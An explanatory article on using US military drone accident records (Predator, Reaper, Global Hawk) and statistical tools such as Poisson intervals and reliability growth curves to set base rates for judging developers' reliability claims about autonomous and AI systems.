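# Using the accident records of remotely piloted aircraft to judge reliability claims for autonomous systems

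## Remotely piloted aircraft, mishap records and base rates

A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft over a radio or satellite link, and an autopilot does part of the work. The US military has sent these aircraft on combat missions since the mid-1990s, and its safety offices count their accidents against the hours flown, which now run into the millions. The count has gaps, but it is a long record of what happened when a new, partly automated kind of machine went from testing into daily use.

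The accident records of remotely piloted aircraft are useful to anyone who has to judge a reliability claim about a newer autonomous system, including one that runs on AI. A developer reports the system's failure rate in tests. A buyer, regulator or insurer then has to predict the failure rate in service, which is a different number.

Suppose a system's reported failure rate is one in 1,000 tasks. The buyer could accept that figure, study the design for what might go wrong, or look up how the test figures of earlier systems held up. If those systems typically failed three times as often in service as in tests, a sensible first guess for the new one is three failures in 1,000. The multiplier, three in this invented case, is a discount factor, which converts a claimed failure rate into a predicted rate in deployment. Most of the work is in finding a defensible value for it and deciding whether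 the earlier systems resemble the new one closely enough to be worth consulting.

### Starting from past cases

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in past cases, used as the starting estimate for a new case. Those past cases are the reference class.

The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated the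 present team slightly below average. Fox had already known this history when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the others. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's method the inside view, which means forecasting from the plan and from progress so far. Taking the outside view means first setting those details aside and looking at what happened in a class of similar cases. This gives what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the estimate one would make knowing only the case's category. Facts about the particular case are then used to adjust the estimate up or down. Kahneman thinks the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome was a fluke, so he does not rest the argument on his own story. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes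 shows that the inside view is far off.

People seldom do this unprompted. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of past cases. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) presented a procedure for using such statistics, called reference class forecasting. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution.

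Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from transport projects, where the average error in cost forecasts was 44.7 percent for rail and 20.4 percent for roads. If poor data or poor models were to blame, he reasons, the errors should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve, but over 70 years they did neither. He instead blames honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation. Anyone reading a developer's test results has reason to consider both, and the outside view helps with both because it starts from outcomes rather than the forecaster's account of the project. The British Treasury told appraisers in 2003 to correct their estimates using data from past projects, and the Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to calculate the corrections, or "uplifts", for each type of project. An uplift corrects a cost estimate in the same way that a discount factor corrects a failure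 rate.

The weak point of reference class forecasting is the choice of class. Flyvbjerg wants the class broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison, but these requirements conflict. The class of all military aircraft includes plenty of accidents, but mostly to aircraft with a pilot on board, while a class limited to one model of drone in its first two years is more comparable but may include only five accidents. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that past records cannot predict an unprecedented outcome. AI forecasters have adopted the vocabulary of this method, but according to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, "outside view" has come to mean more than reference class forecasting. An appeal to the outside view that gives no class and no count does not supply a base rate.

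### The aircraft, the crew and the link

The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* describes the aircraft as one part of a system that also includes a ground control station, a satellite link, and operations and maintenance crews. A pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while a sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons. Two crews usually share a flight. One crew, near the runway, handles takeoff and landing over a line-of-sight radio link, and another in the United States controls the aircraft by satellite for the hours in between.

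Five aircraft recur in the accident literature and in current debates about autonomy:

- The **Predator** (MQ-1), made by General Atomics, was a slow reconnaissance aircraft that later carried missiles. It flew over Bosnia in 1995, and the Air Force had retired it by 2018.
- The **Reaper** (MQ-9) is the Predator's larger and more powerful successor, from the same maker. About 135 remained in the Air Force in May 2026, according to Chomsky (2026), in *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum*.
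- The **Global Hawk** (RQ-4), made by Northrop Grumman, is an unarmed jet for surveillance. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4 Global Hawk* gives it a ceiling of 60,000 feet and an endurance of more than 34 hours.
- The **Gray Eagle** (MQ-1C) is the Army's relative of the Predator. Enlisted soldiers operate it, without conventional stick-and-rudder flying.
- The **V-BAT**, made by Shield AI, is far smaller. It takes off and lands vertically on its tail and needs no runway. Its maker also develops autonomy software.

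The link carries commands up to the aircraft and data about its state back down. A lost link occurs when this connection breaks and the crew can no longer control the aircraft. According to *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, the aircraft then follows a flight path that the crew programmed beforehand, typically back to base, where a line-of-sight link can pick it up again. The procedure varies by aircraft and mission. For a simulation with retired air traffic controllers, they modelled three procedures already in use: turning back after one minute, turning back after eight minutes, and continuing on the planned route.

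The programmed response does not always go as the crew expects. Fern and colleagues cite a Navy Fire Scout robotic helicopter that flew into restricted airspace around Washington in 2010. In September 2017 a Predator disappeared in the Middle East region after its satellite link failed. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reports that investigators could not establish why the crew could not restore the link.

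### What people do and what the autopilot does

How much of the flying is automated differs by aircraft and has changed over time. Predator pilots took off and landed by hand. Between takeoff and landing, the aircraft could follow a preprogrammed path and the controller could leave his seat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002). Reaper crews also landed by hand for years, using the line-of-sight link because the satellite link adds a delay. The Reaper's autopilot can now take off and land, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* adds that a human crew must still ensure safety of flight. The Gray Eagle was designed to take off and land automatically, and has done so hundreds of thousands of times, according to the manufacturer's account in Defense Advancement's *General Atomics Aeronautical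 Systems, Inc*. The Global Hawk is automated from taxiing out to landing, while the crew monitors the flight and can change the route.

None of this is autonomy in the sense that matters for AI. *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (Williams, 2007) inventoried the controls of 15 systems for the Federal Aviation Administration, including the Predator, the Reaper (under its earlier name, Predator B) and the Global Hawk. All 15 could fly between waypoints, which are programmed positions on a map. But Williams wrote that even the most automated "have no autonomy", because they could only follow a route that a human had entered or leave it under human control. By autonomy he meant the ability to formulate flight goals independently. He described four levels of it, from briefly leaving the route to avoid traffic up to planning an entire flight from a goal such as the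 coordinates of a fire, and judged the top level beyond the software of 2007. Software has advanced a long way since then, but many of the recorded hours come from aircraft of the kind he inventoried.

The record is therefore good evidence about how engines, links, crews and fixed automation fail in service, but it contains very little about machines that choose their own course of action. The closest cases are accidents in which the automation met its specification in a situation nobody had foreseen. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes one such accident, involving a Global Hawk whose planning software assigned a speed of 155 knots, meant for descents, whenever two consecutive waypoints differed enough in altitude. Two waypoints on a taxi route differed by that much, so the aircraft accelerated along the ground, failed to make a turn and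 ran off the runway, collapsing its nose gear.

### Mishap classes and the mishap rate

The US military's word for an accident is mishap. The Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap Investigation Process* defines it as an unplanned event, or series of events, that results in damage, injury or occupational illness. Enemy action does not count, so the combat losses over Iran that shrank the Reaper fleet in 2026 stay out of the figures. Severity decides the class, and the Naval Safety Command publishes the current thresholds:

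| Class | Damage | Death or injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to under $600,000 | Injury that costs time from work beyond the day it happened |
| D | $25,000 to under $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |
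| E | Under $25,000 | Any other injury |

A mishap belongs to a class if it meets the criterion in either column. Because remotely piloted aircraft have no one on board, their Class A mishaps usually qualify because of damage.

The rule about destroyed aircraft doesn't cover small drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon sorts its drones into five groups, largely by weight and speed. The loss of a drone in the lighter groups is a Class A mishap only if the cost reaches the threshold, so a wrecked V-BAT may not count as Class A, although a wrecked Reaper always does. The thresholds also change over time. In 2018 the Class A threshold was $2 million, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011*.

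On 31 August 2025, a Reaper came down in the Middle East region after a 19-hour mission, its first flight since a complete engine change. Its crew was at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, and nobody was hurt. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* valued the loss at $23.6 million. Task & Purpose reported that the likely cause was a damaged wire in the fuel system and that the crew tried twice to restart the engine. The statistics count the accident as one Class A mishap, without these details.

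To compare fleets of different sizes, analysts divide the count by exposure, the amount of use over which the failures occurred. For aircraft that is normally flight hours, and the custom is to state the result per 100,000 of them:

mishap rate = (number of mishaps ÷ flight hours) × 100,000

An imaginary fleet with three Class A mishaps in 150,000 hours has a rate of 2 per 100,000 hours. This is one mishap per 50,000 hours on average, or about one chance in 2,500 on a 20-hour flight. The formula works equally well with exposure measured in miles, flights or completed tasks, but comparing a rate per task with a rate per hour requires knowing how long a task takes.

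### Four places a reliability figure can come from

A reliability figure means little unless you know which stage of a system's life it comes from. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study for the Pentagon, describes the sequence of these stages for US weapons.

The requirement comes first, and it is a target rather than a measurement. It should be necessary for the mission, technically attainable, testable and affordable over the system's life. The contractor then designs the system, tests it privately and delivers prototypes.

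Government developmental testing follows, often over several years, mainly to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The operators are seldom typical users, and they generally know in advance what will happen and in what order. Some developmental tests are harsher than normal service, particularly those that deliberately speed up wear, but many leave out stresses the system will face later. The failure rate in the opening example counts as a developmental test result unless it came from ordinary users doing ordinary work.

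In operational testing, typical operators and maintainers use the whole system, with much less scripting and as much realism as safety and cost permit. The U.S. Army's *Gray Eagle UAS completes IOT&E* describes flying the aircraft by day and night at a realistic tempo while evaluators tracked measures such as maintenance hours. The test precedes the decision on full-rate production and usually lasts only a few months, so it cannot catch every problem. The field record then shows what happened in actual service.

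The events being counted, as well as the conditions, can change between these stages. At the hypothetical rate of 2 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, a 1,000-hour test would almost certainly produce no mishaps (the average would be 0.02). Testers therefore count critical failures, which stop or seriously degrade a mission but usually leave the aircraft intact. The National Research Council found no requirement that developmental and operational testers define or score failures in the same way. It also reports that a substantial share of defense systems were substantially less reliable in operational testing than in developmental testing.

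Test findings and experience in service can also contradict each other. In 2001 the Pentagon's operational test office declared the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable", partly because crews could not launch it in rain, snow, ice, frost or fog. Commanders still sent it to Afghanistan that autumn. After reading the test report, one Air Force general told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "It's working well with us." At least three Predators crashed in that campaign, two of them because ice had formed on their wings.

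## Estimating a mishap rate and its trend

For each type of aircraft, the Air Force Safety Center publishes a table of mishaps and flight hours by fiscal year, which in the US runs from October to September. Adding up the years gives a lifetime record for each of the Air Force's three main drones:

| Aircraft | Class A mishaps | Flight hours | Rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 134 | 2,079,054 | 6.4 |
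| Reaper (to fiscal 2021) | 62 | 2,673,310 | 2.3 |
| Global Hawk | 9 | 311,280 | 2.9 |

The figures in the last column are usually poor base rates for a new remotely piloted aircraft, because each aircraft's mishap rate changed so much over its life.

### Why a lifetime average misleads

The Predator had 11 Class A mishaps in its first 25,047 hours, or 44 per 100,000 hours. From fiscal 2010 to 2017 its rate was about 4.4. Its lifetime rate of 6.4 would have been too low by a factor of seven for a unit receiving the first Predators, and too high by almost half for a commander in 2015.

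The years in between fit the same pattern. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) cites a loss rate of 14.2 Predators per 100,000 hours for the five years to fiscal 2005, during which the fleet's total hours grew from 17,476 to 140,735. This rate counts only lost aircraft, so the Class A rate was probably somewhat higher. The earliest rate may be too low, because Aviation Safety Network's *General Atomics MQ-1 Predator* lists two Predators lost over Bosnia in August 1995, before the Safety Center's table begins.

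A lifetime average also hides whether the mishap rate rose or fell along the way. Jaussi and Hoffmann calculated the Reaper's lifetime average at fixed points in its service, and the differences between the cumulative totals at those points give the rate for each interval. The last row below uses the Safety Center's total for 2021. The counts are rounded because Jaussi and Hoffmann interpolated between yearly totals.

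| Reaper flight hours | Class A mishaps in this stretch | Rate in this stretch | Lifetime average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100,000 | 12 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 to 506,250 | 9 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 506,250 to 1,139,063 | 19 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,139,063 to 2,673,310 | 22 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The lifetime average falls in every row, but most of the improvement came early. In the third stretch the rate rose, yet the average kept falling because the first 100,000 hours, when the rate was high, made up a shrinking share of the total. A developer's plot of the cumulative failure rate will nearly always look reassuring, so it is worth asking for the failures and exposure for the most recent period alone.

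Heavy use explains why so many Predators crashed, but it doesn't explain their mishap rate, which already divides by hours flown. When the fleet's rate stood at about 6.6, an officer in charge of Predators told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was "unfair" to see this as comparatively high, because a small fleet was flying so many hours. He made a better argument when he pointed out that the rate was falling.

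### How much of a change is chance

In fiscal 2015 the Reaper had 11 Class A mishaps in 199,967 hours, or 5.5 per 100,000. In fiscal 2018 it had 2 in 342,410 hours, or 0.6. The second rate is about a ninth of the first, but both are based on few mishaps, and such small counts can vary a lot by chance.

The usual tool for judging this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly n events is

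P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n ÷ n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The expected number m is the underlying rate multiplied by the hours flown. Take a fleet that should have six mishaps a year on average. It will have exactly six in only 16 percent of years. It will have three or fewer in 15 percent of years and nine or more in another 15 percent, with nothing about the aircraft or the crews having changed.

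An analyst has the opposite problem: the count is known and the underlying rate is not. A 95 percent Poisson interval gives the range of expected numbers that are reasonably compatible with the count. Its lower end is the expected number at which a count this high or higher would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper end is the expected number at which a count this low or lower would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. The results for a few counts are:

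| Mishaps counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 11 | 5.5 to 19.7 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| 62 | 47.5 to 79.5 |

Dividing these by the hours gives rates. For 2018, two mishaps in 342,410 hours give an interval of 0.07 to 2.1 per 100,000 hours. For 2015, 11 mishaps in 199,967 hours give 2.7 to 9.8. The intervals don't overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, the chance of at least 11 of the 13 mishaps falling in 2015 would have been about 1 in 1,700. That overstates the case somewhat, because these two years were picked for being so far apart, and the best and worst of a dozen years will always look different. But there is independent evidence of a problem in 2015. Air Force Times reported that at least seven Reapers crashed between about 2013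 and 2016 after their generators failed in flight.

Most year-to-year changes are much less informative. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports four Class A mishaps among all Air Force drones in 2022 and nine in 2023. If flying hours were about equal in the two years, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

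The same method gives intervals for the lifetime rates. The Predator's rate of 6.4 has an interval of 5.4 to 7.6 and the Reaper's 2.3 has an interval of 1.8 to 3.0, so the Reaper's record is clearly better. The Global Hawk's 2.9 is based on only nine mishaps, so its interval, 1.3 to 5.5, is too wide to tell whether it is safer or more dangerous per hour than the Reaper.

All of these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that mishaps are independent, but a weak generator installed across a whole fleet causes clusters of accidents. The formula also doesn't account for drift in the rate during the period or for mishaps missing from the table.

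### When nothing has failed yet

Developers often report tests without failures. The observed failure rate is then zero, but zero is not a sound prediction. The Poisson formula gives an upper limit on the true rate at a chosen confidence level.

With an underlying rate of r failures per hour, the expected number in T hours is rT. Putting n = 0 into the formula leaves e^(−rT) as the probability of no failures at all. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

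e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

r ≈ 3 ÷ T

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With no failures in T hours, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T. (The table above has 3.7 for a count of zero because its intervals leave 2.5 percent at each end, whereas this limit leaves the whole 5 percent on one side.)

If a new drone completes 1,000 test hours without a Class A mishap, the upper confidence limit on its mishap rate is 3 per 1,000 hours, or 300 per 100,000, nearly seven times the rate of the earliest Predators. An aircraft with the same mishap rate as those Predators would have a 64 percent chance of completing the test without a mishap. To show with the same confidence that the drone is at least as safe as the average Reaper, at 2.3 per 100,000, its developer would need about 130,000 hours without a mishap. Five test aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each would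 take 26 years to accumulate those hours.

The system imagined at the start, with a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks, would need 3,000 consecutive successes to support the claim at this level of confidence, or about 4,700 tasks if one of them failed. Many software test programmes can run that many tasks. Claims about rare and severe failures are much harder to support in this way.

The limit is valid only if the T hours all come from the same version of the system, since a major redesign makes the earlier hours less relevant. The developer must also choose the starting point before seeing the results, because any system will have a clean record of some length if the count starts the day after its last failure. The limit accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, not for differences between the test and real service.

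### Fitting a growth curve

A system that its makers keep repairing should fail less often over time, and a forecast could take this into account. Reliability engineers commonly use a power law for this purpose:

N(T) = aT^b

N(T) is the expected number of failures in the first T hours, a sets the overall level, and b, the growth exponent, describes the trend. The failure rate is constant if b is 1, falls if b is below 1, and rises if b is above 1. The engineer J. T. Duane described the pattern as a learning curve in the 1960s, and Larry Crow later gave it a statistical form, in which failures still follow a Poisson process but the rate changes with use. *Bayesian Reliability Analysis of the Power Law Process* (2020) cites both men's papers. *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters of Software Reliability* (2013) includes the formula among its models of software failures, although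 engineers devised it for hardware under test.

The rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, abT^(b−1). This equals b × N(T)/T, so under the model the current rate is b times the lifetime average.

Two points are enough to calculate b. The Predator had 11 mishaps at 25,047 hours and 134 at 2,079,054, so

b = ln(134 ÷ 11) ÷ ln(2,079,054 ÷ 25,047) = 2.50 ÷ 4.42 ≈ 0.57

The implied rate at the end of the Predator's career is 0.57 × 6.4, or about 3.7 per 100,000 hours. A similar calculation from the Reaper's early years gives b ≈ 0.46 and a final rate of about 1.1. The actual rates in the last years of the tables were 4.8 for the Predator and 1.7 for the Reaper, so both fleets improved less than the curves predicted.

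But a two-point fit ignores everything between its endpoints and depends heavily on where it starts. If the Reaper's starting point moves to 100,000 hours, b rises from 0.46 to 0.51. A better method is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of b that makes the whole observed pattern of mishaps most probable. When the hours t₁, t₂, … at which each of n failures occurred are known, the estimate is

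b = n ÷ [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

The published figures group the mishaps into periods, so the calculation is slightly longer but follows the same principle. For the Reaper, Jaussi and Hoffmann's seven points and the 2021 total are sufficient. For the Predator, the total hours by the end of fiscal 2009 must be estimated. Jaussi and Hoffmann put the total at 140,735 hours by the end of fiscal 2005, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* gives about 79,000 hours for fiscal 2007 alone and 239,000 for fiscal 2011. Filling in the years between suggests a total of roughly 570,000 hours by the end of fiscal 2009. Any total from 500,000 to 650,000 gives nearly the same exponent.

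| | Predator | Reaper |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent b, two-point fit | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Exponent b, maximum likelihood | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Implied final rate, two-point fit | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Implied final rate, maximum likelihood | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Actual rate in the last years of the table | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The two aircraft have the same estimated exponent, although the margins are wide (roughly ±0.10 for the Predator and ±0.15 for the Reaper). They differ in a, which is about 25 for the Predator and 10 for the Reaper when T is in units of 100,000 hours. After the same number of flight hours, the Predator had therefore accumulated about two and a half times as many mishaps as the Reaper.

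The better fit removes some of the Reaper's shortfall. Comparing averages removes more of it, because the curve's 1.3 is the rate at its very end, whereas the Reaper's 1.7 is an average over years. Over the Reaper's last 950,000 hours, the curve averages 1.4. An actual rate of 1.7 over that many hours would mean about 16 mishaps, and the Poisson interval for 16 mishaps corresponds to rates of 1.0 to 2.7. That range includes 1.4, so the Reaper's record is compatible with the curve.

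The Predator's record is harder to reconcile with the curve, which falls from 6.3 at the end of fiscal 2009 to 3.5 at retirement and averages about 4.5. The actual rate averaged 4.4 but ended at 4.8. The model's average was therefore about right, but its prediction of continued improvement was wrong.

### Would the curve have predicted anything?

A forecaster has to fit a curve to a partial record and wait for later data, without the hindsight that a complete record provides. Such a forecast can be tried at two points in the Reaper's record.

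The first is 506,250 hours, which the fleet reached in fiscal 2014. It had had 21 Class A mishaps by then, most of them early, and the fitted exponent is 0.38, which implies a rapidly falling mishap rate. The curve predicts about 8 mishaps in the next 633,000 hours, but there were 19. Even the top of the exponent's margin of error gives only about 14. Ignoring the trend and assuming that the average rate after the first 100,000 hours would continue gives 15, which is also too low but much closer than the curve's prediction.

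The second point is 1,139,063 hours, early in fiscal 2017. The exponent fitted to the record up to then is 0.59, and the curve predicts 26 mishaps over the next 1.53 million hours, compared with the 22 that occurred. This time the constant-rate forecast is much too high, at 47, because the years of generator failures raised the rate it carries forward.

Two trials on one aircraft can't show which method is better, but in them the growth curve missed a new fault and the constant rate missed a repair. It seems sensible to calculate both and treat the difference between them as part of the uncertainty. Credit for future improvement is easier to justify when the developer can name the fault, the fix and the date the fix will reach the fleet.

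Under this model, the mishap rate falls slowly at these exponents. With b at 0.55, halving the current rate takes 4.7 times the accumulated hours, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 170 times. With b at 0.7, a tenfold cut takes more than 2,000 times the hours. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses Crow's model to estimate how many miles self-driving vehicles need before they reach a target failure rate, and small errors in b cause very large errors in such estimates.

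### Why the rates fell

The growth curve shows that the mishap rate is falling but doesn't explain why. Several things changed at once in the drone fleets, and not all of them apply to other systems.

Redesign has the most specific evidence. After the generator failures, the Air Force fitted Reapers with an alternator that could supply power for a while if the generator failed, Air Force Times reported in 2018. It also began buying a later model, the Block 5, with a new generator and a backup. Generators don't appear in the Safety Center's short descriptions of Reaper mishaps in fiscal 2017. The rate then fell from 3.0 in the third stretch of the Reaper's career to 1.4 in the fourth, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in 30. If all seven known generator losses fell in the third stretch, the rate there would have been 1.9 without them, and generator failures would account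 for around two-thirds of the drop. Ken Pascoe, a systems safety engineer at the Safety Center, had credited "design and system re-engineering" for the falling rates before this episode, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Crew experience is a plausible reason for the falling mishap rate, but its effect is harder to isolate. Air Force Times attributes the sharp early declines to operators getting more practice as well as to growing flight hours. Safety boards investigated hard landings and lost links, and Colonel William Culver, then chief of the aviation safety division, said that these had become less common as a result. But crews gained experience in the same years that engineers modified the aircraft and commanders changed the procedures, so fleet totals can't separate these effects. Separating them would take something like a comparison of new and experienced crews on the same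 version of the aircraft.

Some of the improvement in the combined mishap rate for all drones comes from replacing one type with another. Suppose the Predator's rate stays at 4.4 and the Reaper's at 2.3. If Predators fly three-quarters of the hours, the combined rate is 3.9. If they fly only one-quarter, it is 2.8, a drop of more than a quarter, although neither aircraft has become safer. An AI developer's overall failure rate can fall in the same way when users move to a newer model, whether or not the old one has improved.

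The mix of missions can have a similar effect within a single type. If an aircraft has 20 takeoff and landing mishaps per 100,000 flights, plus 1 mishap per 100,000 hours in the air, its overall rate is 3 per 100,000 hours on ten-hour flights and 2 on 20-hour flights. Longer flights mean fewer takeoffs and landings per hour, so a fleet that moves from training to long surveillance missions will look safer per hour. The yearly tables list hours but not how crews spent them, so the size of this effect in the record is unknown.

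Of these causes, only redesign and experience make the same job safer. A forecast for a new system should assume a similar improvement from them only if its developer will have comparable opportunities to find and fix faults. The Reaper's record shows that such fixes can't be taken for granted. One Reaper crashed into the Mediterranean in December 2024 after its propeller came loose from the engine. The manufacturer thought the most likely cause was a retaining ring, a part with a "history of excessive wear and failure", according to the accident report. The aircraft was about halfway to the 3,000-hour mark at which mechanics would have replaced the ring.

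### Bringing the series up to 2026

Recent figures are less detailed than the tables, and most combine all of the Air Force's drones. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* lists three Class A mishaps in 2018, six a year from 2019 to 2021, four in 2022, nine in 2023 and seven in 2024. There had been three in 2025 by the time it appeared in August, and the loss of a Reaper on 31 August brought that year's total to at least four.

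The counts give little sign of a trend, although the article describes them as an overall increase since a low point in 2018. Starting from the lowest year makes some increase almost inevitable. From 2018 to 2024 the counts average 5.9 a year. If mishaps occurred independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the variance of the yearly counts should be about equal to their average. The actual variance is 3.8, so the counts are, if anything, steadier than expected by chance.

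The mishap rate for fiscal 2023 was 2.91 per 100,000 hours, the highest since 3.58 in fiscal 2016, according to Air Force Times (2024). The Air Force had not supplied the flight hours used to calculate the rate, but a Poisson interval can be calculated without them because its width relative to the rate depends only on the number of mishaps. If there were nine mishaps, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 5.5, which includes the Reaper's rate of 1.7 in its last tabulated years.

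Counts and rates from different publications don't always match. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* charts Air Force data in which "rate-producing" mishaps are those that happen in flight, and ground accidents are counted separately. In September 2023, a Reaper's propeller killed a test engineer, Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, while she was taking readings on the ground. Her death meets the definition of a Class A mishap, but it wouldn't be included in a rate based on accidents in flight. Dividing a total count by flight hours can therefore give a higher rate than the official one.

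The newest figures are also provisional. Air Force Times counted four Class A mishaps for the Reaper in fiscal 2017 and called the rate the aircraft's lowest yet, but the Safety Center's later table has six. For fiscal 2011, the Air Force first announced 13 mishaps among its drones, or 3.8 per 100,000 hours, but the later tables add up to 15, or 4.4 per 100,000 hours. Counts can change as investigations progress, so a record low in the latest year is somewhat suspect until the figures settle.

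There is only indirect evidence for 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025. Preliminary data showed 11 such mishaps by late May 2026, the lowest rate per flight hour of the decade so far. Neither figure separates drones from other aircraft. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* found 12 Reapers lost to accidents in Air Force reports going back to 2021, but it doesn't give the flight hours needed to calculate a rate.

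Stassis (2026) reports in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* that the Air Force stopped production of its Reapers in 2020 and that its inventory fell by more than half between fiscal 2022 and May 2026. A smaller fleet will probably fly fewer hours and have fewer accidents, so the yearly count could drop even if the accident rate stays the same. With no new aircraft arriving, the fleet is also getting older, which could raise the rate.

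A reasonable base rate for the Reaper in 2026 is about 2 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, though anything from 1 to 3 is plausible. This estimate is based on the rates of 1.7 for the last tabulated years and 2.91 for fiscal 2023, and it applies to a mature aircraft that has flown millions of hours. For a type just entering service, better starting points are the rates per 100,000 hours from early in each aircraft's service, which were 11.5 over the Reaper's first 100,000 hours and 44 over the Predator's first 25,000.

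## Choosing which manned aircraft to compare with

The Reaper has had 2.3 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over its lifetime. In the Air Force Safety Center's tables, the T-6, a propeller-driven trainer, has a rate of 0.2, about a tenth of the Reaper's. The F-22, a stealth fighter, has a rate of 7.0, about three times the Reaper's. A critic of drones could therefore use accurate figures to make the Reaper look unsafe by comparing it with the T-6, and a manufacturer could make it look safe by comparing it with the F-22.

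The ranking also depends on which accidents one counts. For every 100,000 flight hours, the Air Force has lost 1.6 Reapers and 1.1 F-22s in accidents, so on this measure the fighter is somewhat safer than the drone.

### How an aircraft's price affects its mishap rate

These rates imply that about 70 percent of the Reaper's Class A mishaps destroyed the aircraft, compared with about 16 percent of the F-22's. Most of the F-22's other mishaps presumably counted as Class A because of the repair bill. Expensive aircraft have expensive parts, so they need less physical damage to reach the $2.5 million threshold. Air Force Times describes an accident in which an F-35 fighter's engine sucked in a flashlight, causing about $4 million in damage. That would count as one Class A mishap, and so would the crash of a whole Predator, which cost $3.7 million to $5 million around 2010, according to AVweb's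 *Accident Rates*.

The threshold distorts comparisons between whole fleets too. Air Force Times published separate rates for the Air Force's drones and its manned aircraft in fiscal 2023:

| Events counted, per 100,000 hours | Drones | Manned aircraft | Drone rate ÷ manned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps | 2.91 | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| Class B mishaps | 0.23 | 1.95 | 0.1 |
| Class A and B together | 3.14 | 3.13 | 1.0 |
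| Destroyed aircraft (estimate) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 7 |

The last row is an estimate because the Air Force did not release the flight hours. It lost ten aircraft at a rate of 0.58 per 100,000 hours, which implies about 1.7 million hours in total. If the drone rate of 2.91 reflects nine mishaps, drones flew about 310,000 of those hours. Six of the ten lost aircraft were Reapers, and the estimate assumes that the other four were manned.

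Depending on the row, drones were therefore seven times as accident-prone as manned aircraft, equally accident-prone or much safer. The results for fiscal 2021 were similarly mixed. Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022) gives drones twice the manned rate of Class A mishaps (1.96 against 0.94) but a lower combined rate for Classes A and B (2.61 against 3.44). Drones seem to have few accidents of moderate cost, probably because a Reaper has only one engine and cheaper parts, so a fault tends to lead to either a modest repair or a crash.

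### Three rates for general aviation

Defenders of drones often compare them with general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying except the airlines, much of it in small private planes. Published accident rates for general aviation include about 1, 7.2 and more than 12 per 100,000 hours.

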